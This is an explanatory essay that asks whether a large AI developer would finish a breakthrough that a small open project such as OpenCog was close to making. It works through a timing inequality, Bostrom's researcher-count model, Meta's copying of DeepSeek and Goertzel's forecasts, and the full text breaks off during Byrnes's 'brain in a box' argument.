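# Would a large AI developer complete a breakthrough that a small open project was close to making?

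## The question and where it came from

When a small group working in public comes close to a result that a much larger organisation wants, the organisation can read the group's papers and code and put more people and machines on the remaining work than the group will ever have. The question is whether the larger organisation would then finish first. People who expect someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, have argued about this for years. The question also arises for smaller results, such as a mathematical proof or a new kind of software. These cases are more useful as evidence because in some of them someone has already finished the work.

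A large developer is a company that can assign far more specialists, money and computing hardware to a problem than the small project it is compared with. A small open project is an independent group of academics or volunteers, or a small organisation, that publishes its methods, code or plans as it works. Size is relative, so a start-up with fifty engineers is a large developer compared with three volunteers, but not compared with Google. The final step is the work that remains between the project's visible progress and the first demonstration of the capability. This step may be long and may contain most of the difficulty, and the project's own members can be wrong about how much is left.

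### Five stages and several endings

The scenario has five stages. First, the project's progress becomes visible through a paper, a demonstration or working code. Second, someone at the company who can assign staff comes to believe that the project is close to something valuable. Third, the company decides how to respond. Fourth, if it decides to compete, it has to catch up by learning what the project learned along the way, including whatever nobody wrote down. Fifth, both sides work on the final step, and one of them demonstrates the result first.

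Overtaking the small project is only one possible outcome. The company may buy the project or hire its leading people, which makes it hard to say which side finished the work. It may contribute money, hardware or staff time and leave the project in charge. It may wait for the project to succeed, then build its own version at lower risk because it knows the idea can work. Or it may never react, because nobody with authority noticed or because those who did were unimpressed. Companies also change their responses, and one that sponsors a project for years may later hire its founder.

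Hardly anyone writes about a company that failed to look at a piece of open-source software, so any collection of known cases will contain too few such failures and make large developers look more alert than they are.

### The timing condition

Count time from the day on which the project's progress becomes visible, and let *T* be the time the project still needs from that day. The company has four delays to get through: *n* to notice, *d* to decide, *c* to catch up and *f* to complete the final step. It finishes first if

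*n* + *d* + *c* + *f* < *T*.

Suppose the project needs another 12 months (all numbers here are invented). If a company notices after 3 months, then takes 2 months to decide, 2 to catch up and 3 to complete the work, it finishes after 10 months, 2 months before the project. If it notices only at month 8, it finishes at month 15, 3 months after the project.

In this example the last three delays add up to 7 months, so the company has to notice within 5. If it notices later, it can win only by working faster. A company that notices at month 8 and takes 2 months to decide has less than 2 months to catch up and complete the work, which would otherwise take 5 months. Comparing budgets is therefore not enough to predict the winner. Money can shorten *c* and *f* up to a point, but it does much less to shorten *n*, and a big organisation may well have a longer *d* than a small one because more people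 have to agree.

The inequality simplifies by treating as separate some quantities that in practice change together. Publicity that alerts the company can also bring the project volunteers and donations, which lowers *T*. If the company hires two of the project's best programmers, *c* falls and *T* rises. A company that was already working on the problem may have almost nothing to catch up on, and it may finish first without having noticed the project. The project would then have lost, but the company would not have completed what somebody else had begun.

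*T* can also be infinite, because research projects sometimes stall, lose their funding or follow a design that does not work. If the project would never have finished, a company that completes the work at any date satisfies the condition, though "race" describes this case poorly. If the design is wrong, *f* is infinite too, because nobody can complete the breakthrough with it.

### OpenCog and the AGI Sputnik moment

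Much of the argument about AGI goes back to OpenCog, an open-source attempt at AGI that began in 2008 under the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. According to LittleSis, a public database of ties between organisations, its first code came from the Cognition Engine, which had been proprietary software of Goertzel's company Novamente. *OpenCog* (Hart and Goertzel, 2008) introduced the framework that March at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis. The framework was meant to combine many AI methods, such as logical reasoning and machine learning, in one system.

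Google was among OpenCog's early sponsors. *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's own news page, mentions eleven students who spent the summer of 2008 writing code for the project with Google's financial support. A well-funded company therefore had some contact with the project from its first year, and helped it. This is weak evidence about how Google would have behaved in a race, because the money came through a general programme for open-source software. Google could have funded the students without anyone there judging that OpenCog was close to a breakthrough.

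By Goertzel's own account, the project was not close to a breakthrough. Goertzel (2010), in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented about 40% of the underlying design, and added that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. They had chosen which parts to build largely to suit Novamente's commercial projects rather than AGI research. He wanted $25 million to go at full speed, enough for 33 people for five years at $5 million a year, though $10 million might be enough outside the United States. The team would build an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child, and then teach and extend it. He thought it might take three years, or seven to eight.

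The following year Goertzel gave a longer estimate for a more ambitious goal. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, an interview with Dambrot (2011), he guessed that a decade of work on his plan would lead to a human-level thinking machine. He also told Dambrot that programmers around the world were working on the project, with money largely from applied projects. One of these was a video-game character that the Hong Kong government and Novamente were jointly funding.

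These are all estimates of *T*, and they are long. Even if Goertzel was right about the design, a rival would have had years to notice, but it would have had trouble catching up. Goertzel told a reader of the 2010 post that, for rapid success, at least half the team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente's software, because newcomers would take too long to learn it. If so, the quickest way for a company to catch up was to hire the people who already knew the system.

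Twenty-five million dollars is not much for a large technology company, or for the wealthy individuals whom Goertzel had approached. He reported that some of them were interested but not confident enough to pay. A funder who consulted an AI expert at a local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries off. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration impressive enough to override such advice. He called this an "AGI Sputnik" moment, after the 1957 Soviet satellite that made the world take space flight seriously. But the demonstration itself required serious funding, a chicken-and-egg problem, as he called it, for which he had no firm solution.

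*AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, dates the term to a 2011 interview, but Goertzel was already using it in the October 2010 post. The entry cites a narrower precedent from chess, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov and impressed the public with what a machine could do at a single task. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the fullest definition of an AGI Sputnik moment, as a technical achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and to policy makers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term.

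Goertzel expected the right demonstration to pay for OpenCog "plus a lot of other AGI projects in parallel". He meant this as good news, but it is also a problem for a project that hopes to finish first, because the disbelief that kept money away from OpenCog had also kept competitors away. A company whose advisers think that AGI is centuries off has no reason to race for it, even if it can easily read the code. A convincing demonstration quickly ends that disbelief. The project's *T* falls because funders are now willing to pay, but *n* and *d* also fall for every company that follows the news. The project would start with more knowledge of its own design, but its new rivals would already have staff and running machines while it was still recruiting.

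The original Sputnik is an awkward precedent in this respect. The Soviet Union's launch set off a race in which both superpowers spent heavily for years, but the United States landed people on the Moon.

Goertzel and Pitt partly anticipated this. Writing about regulation, they argued that a ban on AGI after a Sputnik moment would fail because some nations would eagerly go ahead for the benefits. Companies would have the same incentive. Goertzel and Pitt also granted that outsiders could take an open project's concepts and tools and develop them in private. They were thinking more of people with selfish or evil purposes than of ordinary competitors, and on balance they still preferred open development. By then the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit that had co-founded OpenCog, had come to favour closed approaches.

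A reader had raised a similar worry with Goertzel under the 2010 post, asking whether "bad guys" might use a detailed description of how to build AGI to build it faster if he published one. Goertzel answered that any powerful technology can serve good or evil, and that the well-meaning developers had the opportunity to get there first. His answer assumes that they would win the race, which is what the reader doubted.

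Goertzel and Pitt also pointed out that the same AGI concepts take less time to implement with every decade, as hardware, programming languages and algorithms improve. They concluded that serious work should start early, while progress was still slow enough for ethical thinking to keep up. But better tools also help latecomers. If a project publishes its design and then spends ten years short of money, a company that starts in the tenth year can build from the same design with far better equipment than the project had when it began.

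### Compute, open-weight models and agents

Goertzel's budget allotted $4.3 million of its $5 million a year to salaries and the rest to hardware and the office. AI developers have now announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of that money buys compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. People measure compute in operations, chip-hours or money.

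Training is the process in which a model, the program at the core of an AI system, learns from a large set of examples. It repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the trained model also takes compute, and developers have found that a model often does better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science if it uses more compute before answering. Two groups with the same model may therefore get different results from it. A company that owns many chips can move some of them to a new problem at short notice, whereas a small project has to find the money first.

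An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Open source in the full sense also requires releasing the code, training data and documentation on terms that let people use and change them freely, though experts still disagree about exactly which parts must be public. Both large companies and small open projects release open-weight models. A small project that could never afford to train a capable model can start from one that somebody else paid for.

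The group usually can't download the best model available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. That lag would hardly matter over a ten-year research programme, but it could decide a twelve-month race if the final step needs an ability that only the newest models have.

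The same document defines an AI agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, using the web or handing work to other agents. With agents, hardware can do some of the work of staff. In 2010, Goertzel's rival would have had to take programmers off other work and teach them the OpenCog design. A company with good agents can give them a project's published code and let them start, paying for the compute they use. A small project can use agents too, but only as many as it can afford to run.

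Work on AI agents has also produced open projects that are hard to overlook. According to the Singapore document, OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history early in 2026. Every large developer almost certainly noticed OpenClaw within a few weeks, whereas OpenCog's founder spent years trying to persuade people with money that his project deserved a serious look.

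## Why a large developer might finish first

In September 2013, LessWrong contributor Phil Goetz wrote, "The race to win the Singularity is over, and Google has won" (Goetz 2013, *I know when the Singularity will occur*). The Singularity here means the moment when an AI begins to rewrite its own code and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Goetz argued that Google had the most computing capacity, the most experience spreading work over many machines, the best group of people able to work on AI, and the largest stores of online, personal and scanned-book data. By his estimate, a rival given a billion dollars that day would start 15 years and about $299 billion behind.

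He put Google's market value at $300 billion in the comments, so the second figure is apparently that value minus the billion. Market value reflects what investors think a company is worth, not what it has spent or would spend on AI, so the second figure is little help in estimating how far behind a rival would be.

Goetz was half joking. The title refers to his prediction that the event would happen between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when Google's servers are least busy. In a note added to the post, he wrote that he did not really believe all of it, only that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate. His main interest was how fast the first AI would improve itself if a large organisation had built it.

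One commenter pointed out how little this weaker claim establishes. If one person holds ten of a lottery's thousand tickets and everyone else holds one, that person is the most likely winner but has only a 1% chance. The commenter asked for a probability for Google and did not get one. Another commenter said that Microsoft and IBM had each looked like the winner before. Goetz replied that neither company had ever acted as though AI was its goal, built the hardware for it, or collected the data.

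Thirteen years later, the scepticism about naming a winner looks justified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far ahead of Meta in the market, according to a June 2026 CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?* Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2013. Google's own researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely successful product on it. Both newcomers raised billions of dollars along the way, so a 2013 prediction that "some company with a very large budget" would win, rather than Google specifically, has held up well so far.

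### The capital behind first examples

Goetz had a better argument, which does not depend on Google. He asked readers to look at similarly ambitious technologies to estimate how much capital it would take to produce the first AI of average human level. Large investments had paid for the first flight to the Moon and the first sequence of the human genome. He wrote that a very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and sequenced the genome alone, but nobody did.

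He added in the comments that the sums might follow a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Large corporations would then deserve more weight than lone hackers, however many hackers there were. This assumes that the chance of success rises roughly in proportion to the money spent. If success depends more on how many different ideas people try, a thousand hackers each trying a different idea may be more likely to succeed than one company trying three.

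Apollo and the genome project are only two examples, and in both the basic science was known before the project began. Engineers already knew the physics of a flight to the Moon, and biologists had long been able to read short stretches of DNA. An enormous amount of engineering and laboratory work remained, and money can buy that kind of work. One of the commenters thought AI was different because the hard part was the algorithm itself. In this commenter's view, Google's computers would not supply the algorithm, though they would be useful once somebody had an AI, perhaps letting it take off in a day instead of a month.

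Evidence from AI research is more relevant here than evidence from rockets. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a paper on how scientific norms in AI have changed, attributes industry's dominance of the field to its financial resources. Academia no longer drives the field, researchers have moved to companies, and companies are over-represented at the major conferences. Companies have therefore hired much of the expertise that a small group might once have had to itself. This helps companies in general, but it doesn't show how often a company overtakes a particular group that is ahead of it.

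### Copying in one direction

A company does not have to publish what it learns, so it can use its own private findings as well as everything the open project publishes. The project can use only the published findings. Whenever the project advances, the company can advance too, once it has read and reproduced the work. The only knowledge the project then has that the company lacks is what its members have not written down.

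In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that if every developer had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the remaining differences between them would come mainly from compute and data. A large developer usually has more of both.

A small open project gives up its edge when it publishes, and it does not get equal odds of winning in return if its rivals keep their research private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which *N* labs all publish their findings about AI capabilities at once. Any lab's discovery moves all the others forward by the same amount, so each lab has a 1/*N* chance of winning whatever it contributes, and none gains an edge by speeding up. The result does not cover private research, which gives a lab a reason to race again.

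Something close to one-way copying happened in January 2025, after the hedge-fund-backed Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model it said matched ChatGPT and similar products at a fraction of the cost. Meta responded that month by setting up four "war rooms" of engineers, according to *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), which relied on reporting by The Information. Two teams were to work out how DeepSeek had kept the cost of training and running its model so low, so that Meta could do the same with its Llama models. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider rebuilding Llama to work more like DeepSeek's model.

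DeepSeek was small only compared with American AI companies. It had trained on 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips, while they used tens of thousands, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was not persuaded that big data centres had become less valuable. He said he would bet that the ability to build them would be "a major advantage", though he was thinking largely of the billions of people who would use Meta's AI.

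Meta's copying of DeepSeek went badly at first. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes CNBC's reporting that Meta gave Llama 4 a mixture-of-experts design partly because of DeepSeek's innovations. Such a model saves compute by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text, while a dense model uses the whole network. Some of Meta's staff had wanted to keep Llama dense. The first versions of Llama 4 came out in April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek's R1. They disappointed some developers and were not much better than the open models from China.

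Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new research unit. In April 2026, 15 months after R1, the unit released Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not better across the board. Meta was trying to reach the front of the field, not just reproduce R1, so 15 months overestimates the time needed to copy a published method. The delay is still a reason not to assume that a rich company can catch up in a few weeks. DeepSeek had also finished its model, whereas an unfinished project gives a company less to copy, and some of what it publishes will turn out to be wrong.

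Small developers copy from large ones too. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp" if claims that they rely on distillation are true. A small project can therefore gain something in return from a company that sells access to its models. But distillation helps little with the final step, because the company can withhold the relevant model until it has finished.

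### One missing idea or several

Bostrom also worked out, in a footnote, how much a group gains from being large. Suppose that each researcher hits on any given key idea at a rate of *r* per year, and that the breakthrough needs *k* such ideas. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years has a chance of

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

of finding any one of them, and a chance of *q*^*k* of finding them all.

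In an invented example, a project has 3 researchers, a company has 30, *r* is 0.05 and *y* is one year. If three ideas are missing and neither group shares anything, the company has a 47% chance of finding all three within the year, and the project has about a 0.3% chance. The company is roughly 170 times as likely to succeed, with only ten times the staff. If two of the ideas are already public, each group needs only one more. The chances are then 78% and 14%, so the company is less than 6 times as likely to succeed.

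Openness can help small groups, and Bostrom thought it would if the winner was whoever added a single final insight to a shared stock of ideas. A group's chance of winning would then rise roughly in proportion to its size, rather than much faster. Even so, if the company with 30 people and the project with three both kept looking until one of them found the last idea, the company would find it first about 91% of the time (30 out of 33).

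A hundred such projects would together have 300 researchers, and the chance that one of them beats the company would also be 91%, but any particular project would have a chance of less than 1%. Bostrom was asking whether some small group might win, which is much easier to predict than which group it will be.

He called the model too simple to be realistic. It treats all researchers as interchangeable, although people who have worked on a design for years are more likely to see what it lacks. If each member of the project were ten times as likely to find the idea as each of the company's researchers, the project and the company would be equally likely to find it first.

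Compute can also give a large developer an advantage. A commenter on Goetz's post who wrote software at Google argued that a company with a large AI of its own would find a more efficient design sooner than an independent team of people would. This was speculation in 2013, when nobody had such an AI. Today a company can use agents to raise the effective value of *n* without hiring anyone, at least on problems where agents are good researchers.

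### Many directions and a late switch

A company can also pursue several approaches at once. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 10% chance of working. A project that pursues one has a 10% chance of success, while a company that pursues all ten has a 65% chance that at least one works. If one of the ten is the project's own approach, the company also has little catching up to do.

Large developers hedge in this way, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 Transformer article on alternatives to today's language models. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for large models that simulate the world. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

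But the 65% assumes that the company pursues each of its ten approaches as seriously as the project pursues its one. A real company probably puts most of its resources into one approach and little into each of the other nine. Transformer also describes researchers who left large developers to work on their alternatives elsewhere. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for decades for a different kind of architecture and now has a start-up, AMI Labs, to pursue it. David Silver left Google DeepMind to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. Each raised about a billion dollars or more, so their projects are no longer small, but apparently neither thought his old employer was the best place for the work. *Towards Industrial Convergence* also cites several studies in which AI research became narrower as industry's role in it grew.

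Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects companies to concentrate on one approach and thinks this will hardly slow them down. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) responded to the argument that AGI must be far away because large language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He accepted the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and estimated when it would arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

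Alexander also points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up by building larger models with more compute. Now that they have done this, a company willing to bet on a new method can give it huge amounts of compute almost at once. Companies will not take that risk while scaling still works. If it stops working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out the proposals they already have, before progress resumes from where it left off.

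In the timing condition, the company's hardware makes *f* short, while *d* depends on how scaling is going. As long as scaling works, *d* has no limit, because the company does not want the new method. Once scaling stalls, *d* is a few months. A small project with a better method therefore has until shortly after scaling stalls to finish without competition from companies of the kind Alexander describes. A project that needs 12 months can do this if scaling keeps working for those 12 months. If scaling stalled last month, every company is about to try the project's published design, along with other proposals.

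Alexander was writing about when AGI will arrive and assumed that a leading company would build it. He offers no evidence for "a few months". Meta knew in January 2025 which design it wanted to learn from, and still needed more than a year to rejoin the leaders. Several companies trying several proposals at once might do better, since only one has to succeed.

### What it means that the project is close

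The argument so far has been about who wins in general, but in this scenario a small project has already got close. That suggests the work did not require tens of thousands of chips from the start.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much this matters. Call a problem hardware-bound if progress on it depends mostly on compute and money, and insight-bound if it depends mostly on having the right idea. Suppose that, before hearing of the project, someone gives an 80% chance that the problem is hardware-bound and a 20% chance that it is insight-bound. Suppose also that a small project would get close in 1% of hardware-bound cases and 20% of insight-bound cases. These numbers are again invented. Then:

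- hardware-bound, with a small project close: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008
- insight-bound, with a small project close: 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040

Given that the small project is close, the chance that the problem is limited by insight rather than hardware is 0.040 / (0.008 + 0.040), or about 83%. Someone who first gave odds of 4 to 1 that hardware was the bottleneck should now give odds of 5 to 1 that it was not. The Moon flight and the genome project may justify the initial 80% estimate for hardware, but they are not a reason to bet on the company once a small project has got close.

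The calculation depends heavily on what "close" means. Outsiders can tell only whether a project looks close, and many projects look closer than they are, including to their own members. In 2011, Goertzel guessed that a human-level machine was a decade away, but none existed by 2021. If a small project would look close in 10% of hardware-bound cases instead of 1%, the 83% falls to 33%.

The final step may also differ from the earlier ones. A project might design a new kind of model and show that it works at a small scale, with only a very expensive training run left to do. Its progress would be good evidence that the design needed insight more than hardware, but not that the training run would too.

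Supporters of the large developer can accept the 83% chance that the problem is insight-bound and still expect the company to win. An insight-bound problem favours a small group as long as nobody else has the insight, but an open project has published it. Suppose the company wins 95% of the time if the problem is hardware-bound, but only 20% of the time if it is insight-bound and the project keeps its insight secret. The company's overall chance is then about 33%. If publication raises the 20% to 70%, the overall chance rises to 74%, even though the 83% hasn't changed.

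How much publication helps the company depends on what is still missing. If the project has published every idea needed, the remaining work is programming, testing and computing, and the company can buy more of all three. If one more idea is needed, the company has to find that too. With ten times as many researchers, it would probably find the idea first if they understood the problem as well as the project's members do, but they may not if they only started reading the code last month.

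## Why a small open project might finish first

To win, a small project has to have the key idea and then finish the work before anyone who reads about the idea does. The chances of these two steps multiply. If there is a 70% chance that the missing idea comes from a small group, and a 20% chance that this group then finishes ahead of every company that copies it, the chance that a small group wins is only 14%. People who favour small projects often argue that such groups have the best ideas, but take it for granted that they would also finish.

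Sometimes a small group both designs a breakthrough and builds it. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published its design at the end of October 2008 and started the network in early January 2009. That gave companies about two months to build it first, but apparently none wanted to. However, Nakamoto had written the code before the paper, so the project was nearly done by the time it became open.

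### Five hundred contributors

In October 2015, a talk by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought the year before, excited some members of an AGI mailing list. In *Is Google Deep Mind Close to Achieving AGI?*, Goertzel (2015) called DeepMind's researchers brilliant but thought that none of their results looked close to human-level AGI, and that the design details they had disclosed didn't amount to a plan for building it. He wrote that a well-managed open-source project could get 500 to 1,000 academics, professional developers and hobbyists working together, "thus far outpacing what even Google Deep Mind can do".

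Goertzel put DeepMind's staff at about 100, so he expected the open project to be larger, since it could recruit people whom no company employs. In Bostrom's model, where the chance of finding an idea depends on the number of researchers, 500 contributors would find a missing idea before 100 employees about 83% of the time. But this assumes that everyone works full-time. If the average contributor gave four hours a week, 500 of them would do the work of 50 full-time staff, and the chance would fall to 33%.

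They would also need to know the software. Goertzel said in 2010 that, for rapid success, at least half the team should already have worked on it. For a team of 500, that means 250 people. According to LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, a Hong Kong government grant in 2013 and 2014 paid for six programmers to work on OpenCog.

One reader of the 2015 post was not sure that even 1,000 people would be enough, because a single brilliant idea can change everything. The reader suggested that quality matters at the beginning and brute force might be enough later. If so, a crowd of contributors is most useful in the later stage, when a company can also recruit people and pay them salaries.

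### OpenCog's forecasts and its budget

Goertzel's forecasts for OpenCog have not come true. In *AGI Toddler Project*, a rough draft of a four-year proposal, Goertzel and Yu offered to build open-source AGI at the level of a human toddler by 2015 for $3 million in total, far less than the $25 million Goertzel had wanted in 2010. OpenCog's roadmap once gave 2019 to 2021 for "Full-On Human Level AGI", which matched his 2011 guess that it would take about a decade.

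His later forecasts are about AGI from any source. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AGI is 5 Years Away!", posted online by the Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute at Florida Atlantic University. In January 2026 he called a breakthrough that year "possible, not probable" (Goertzel, 2026, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*). The contents list of Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a debate from the same year, gives his date as 2029. Over fifteen years, his date has therefore moved eight years later, from 2021 to 2029. That is a better record than always expecting AGI to be ten years away, but a large developer could fulfil the 2029 forecast without any help from OpenCog.

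Goertzel can fairly answer that OpenCog never had the budget his plans called for, let alone one comparable to DeepMind's. LittleSis lists its funders as Goertzel's company Novamente, SingularityNET (an organisation he founded in 2017 to run AI on a decentralised network), Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University through government grants, the Singularity Institute, and the Proteus and Jeffrey Epstein foundations. Much of this money required other work. The grant that paid for the six programmers was for toy robots that could learn and bond with people. Goertzel himself had other jobs while leading OpenCog. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists him as chair of the OpenCog Foundation from 2008 and chief scientist of Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019. A later round of grants for Hyperon, the current version of OpenCog, offered just over $1 million across 13 projects of three to nine months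 each, according to RoboticsTomorrow.

The missed dates are therefore weak evidence about what OpenCog could have done with full funding. But if OpenCog would have succeeded with $25 million and failed without it, money decided the outcome, and large developers have far more of it. Anyone who still thinks a small project can win has to believe that a few tens of millions of dollars are enough and that a hundred times as much adds little. OpenCog's history can't test this, because the project never had that much money.

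OpenCog may have lacked more than money. Epstein Exposed, a site that republishes files released by the US Justice Department, has an OpenCog funding proposal from about 2013. According to the proposal, a full design for human-level AGI, called CogPrime, was complete but left "many medium and lower level algorithmic and implementation problems open". In 2015 Goertzel conceded that neither OpenCog nor DeepMind had yet done anything to convince an open-minded sceptic that it was 90% likely to be on the right path. OpenCog may have had the right idea in outline, but nobody could tell how much work was left.

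### The field in 2020

OpenCog was one of many such projects. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to identify every active attempt to build AGI and found 72. About 30 had five or fewer full-time staff, and another 23 had roughly 5 to 15. Only four had about 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Switzerland. OpenCog was not among the six biggest, so it probably had the equivalent of 30 full-time people at most, five years after Goertzel wrote of 500 to 1,000 contributors.

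Many of the smallest of the 72 projects were start-ups that kept their code private. Of all the projects, 33 had put at least some of their AGI code online, and 39 belonged at least partly to private corporations.

The number of small projects also makes them look more important than they were. If each project had the middle number of staff for its size group, the 53 smallest had about 300 people in total. The four largest had at least 400 if each employed at least 100. Small projects were fragile, too. Of the 70 that Fitzgerald and colleagues now count as active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020, some because an academic leader had retired or moved on. More may have stopped, since a project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any activity since the start of 2018.

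Large companies have since moved into AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at seven big technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, and found none. Amazon has since had an AGI lab. The only Facebook project they listed was a research project called CommAI. By September 2026 its parent company, Meta, wanted to give billions of people a personal "superintelligence", according to International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026). That same month, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even so, the model came from one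 of the four largest projects of 2020.

The 2020 survey left out most work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because there was too much of it. It also left out Google Brain, a Google research group where several inventors of the transformer had worked, because the group focused on narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The leading candidate for AGI grew out of that kind of work, which is a reason to doubt that companies will miss AGI because they work on narrow, profitable problems.

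### Designs that companies pass over

Goertzel argues that the large companies have gone far with an approach that won't reach AGI. He made this argument in 2026 while recruiting for OpenBGI, a new organisation that is to develop and deploy open AGI. He thinks a real AGI design has many parts, including lasting memory, explicit reasoning and a way of dividing attention between goals, and that most of the benefit comes only once they all work together, so a company that keeps improving whatever earns money soonest will never build one. He adds in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that companies whose business depends on transformers can't easily abandon them.

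Goertzel saw signs that others were coming round to this view. By his account, ten times as much training compute now produced only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that improvement was not in the kinds of generalisation that matter for AGI. Senior people had left OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the software company Databricks within about a year. Dileep George, whose AI company Vicarious was one of the medium-sized projects of 2020, was leading a research programme at the Astera Institute with more than $1 billion committed to it. Goertzel thought its mission statement read almost like a paraphrase of what he and his OpenCog colleagues had argued 15 to 20 years earlier.

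GPT-6 Astra came out a few months later. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, so it measures something close to the generalisation that Goertzel found lacking. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The difference supports Goertzel's view that memory matters, but the extra memory came from an adapter around an existing model, so a company may be able to add some of the missing parts without giving up its approach.

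The departures are better evidence that companies leave ideas unexplored than that a small open project would finish one. A programme with $1 billion is large compared with most of the projects in the 2020 survey, and Goertzel says some of the people who left are working in secret. OpenBGI was still looking for managers, researchers and investors when he wrote that human-level AGI might be only 12 to 18 months away, though he thought it could easily take 36 to 48. He also thinks transformers may be a valuable component of AGI, and the large developers have the best ones.

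Most of Goertzel's case for openness is about who should control AGI. In 2015 he did not want a "megacorporation" to own the first one, and by 2026 he was arguing that if a single faction can capture AGI infrastructure, it very probably will. His main example was OpenAI's move from non-profit to commercial company. He wants legal and technical structures that nobody can undo, because he does not think founders can be trusted under enough financial pressure. This may be a good reason to hope that an open project wins, but it does not make one faster. He also makes a commercial argument, that governments, hospitals and banks may hesitate to depend on an AGI they cannot inspect. If they paid for an open one instead, the project could hire more people and might move faster.

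### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a stronger argument that a small team could finish first, though he hopes such teams fail. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a small group with few resources to build superintelligence, with almost no warning to the rest of the world. Superintelligence is AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, and "foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Byrnes thinks that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different learning method will.

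He points to the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome, and evolution changed the design little after the human and chimpanzee lines split. With that design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which they had evolved to do. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find.

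Byrnes also expects this method to need very little compute. His guess, which he defends elsewhere, is that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², in about 23 days at full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly that many chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* relies on a company's ability to give a new method enormous amounts of compute, which would hardly matter if Byrnes is right.

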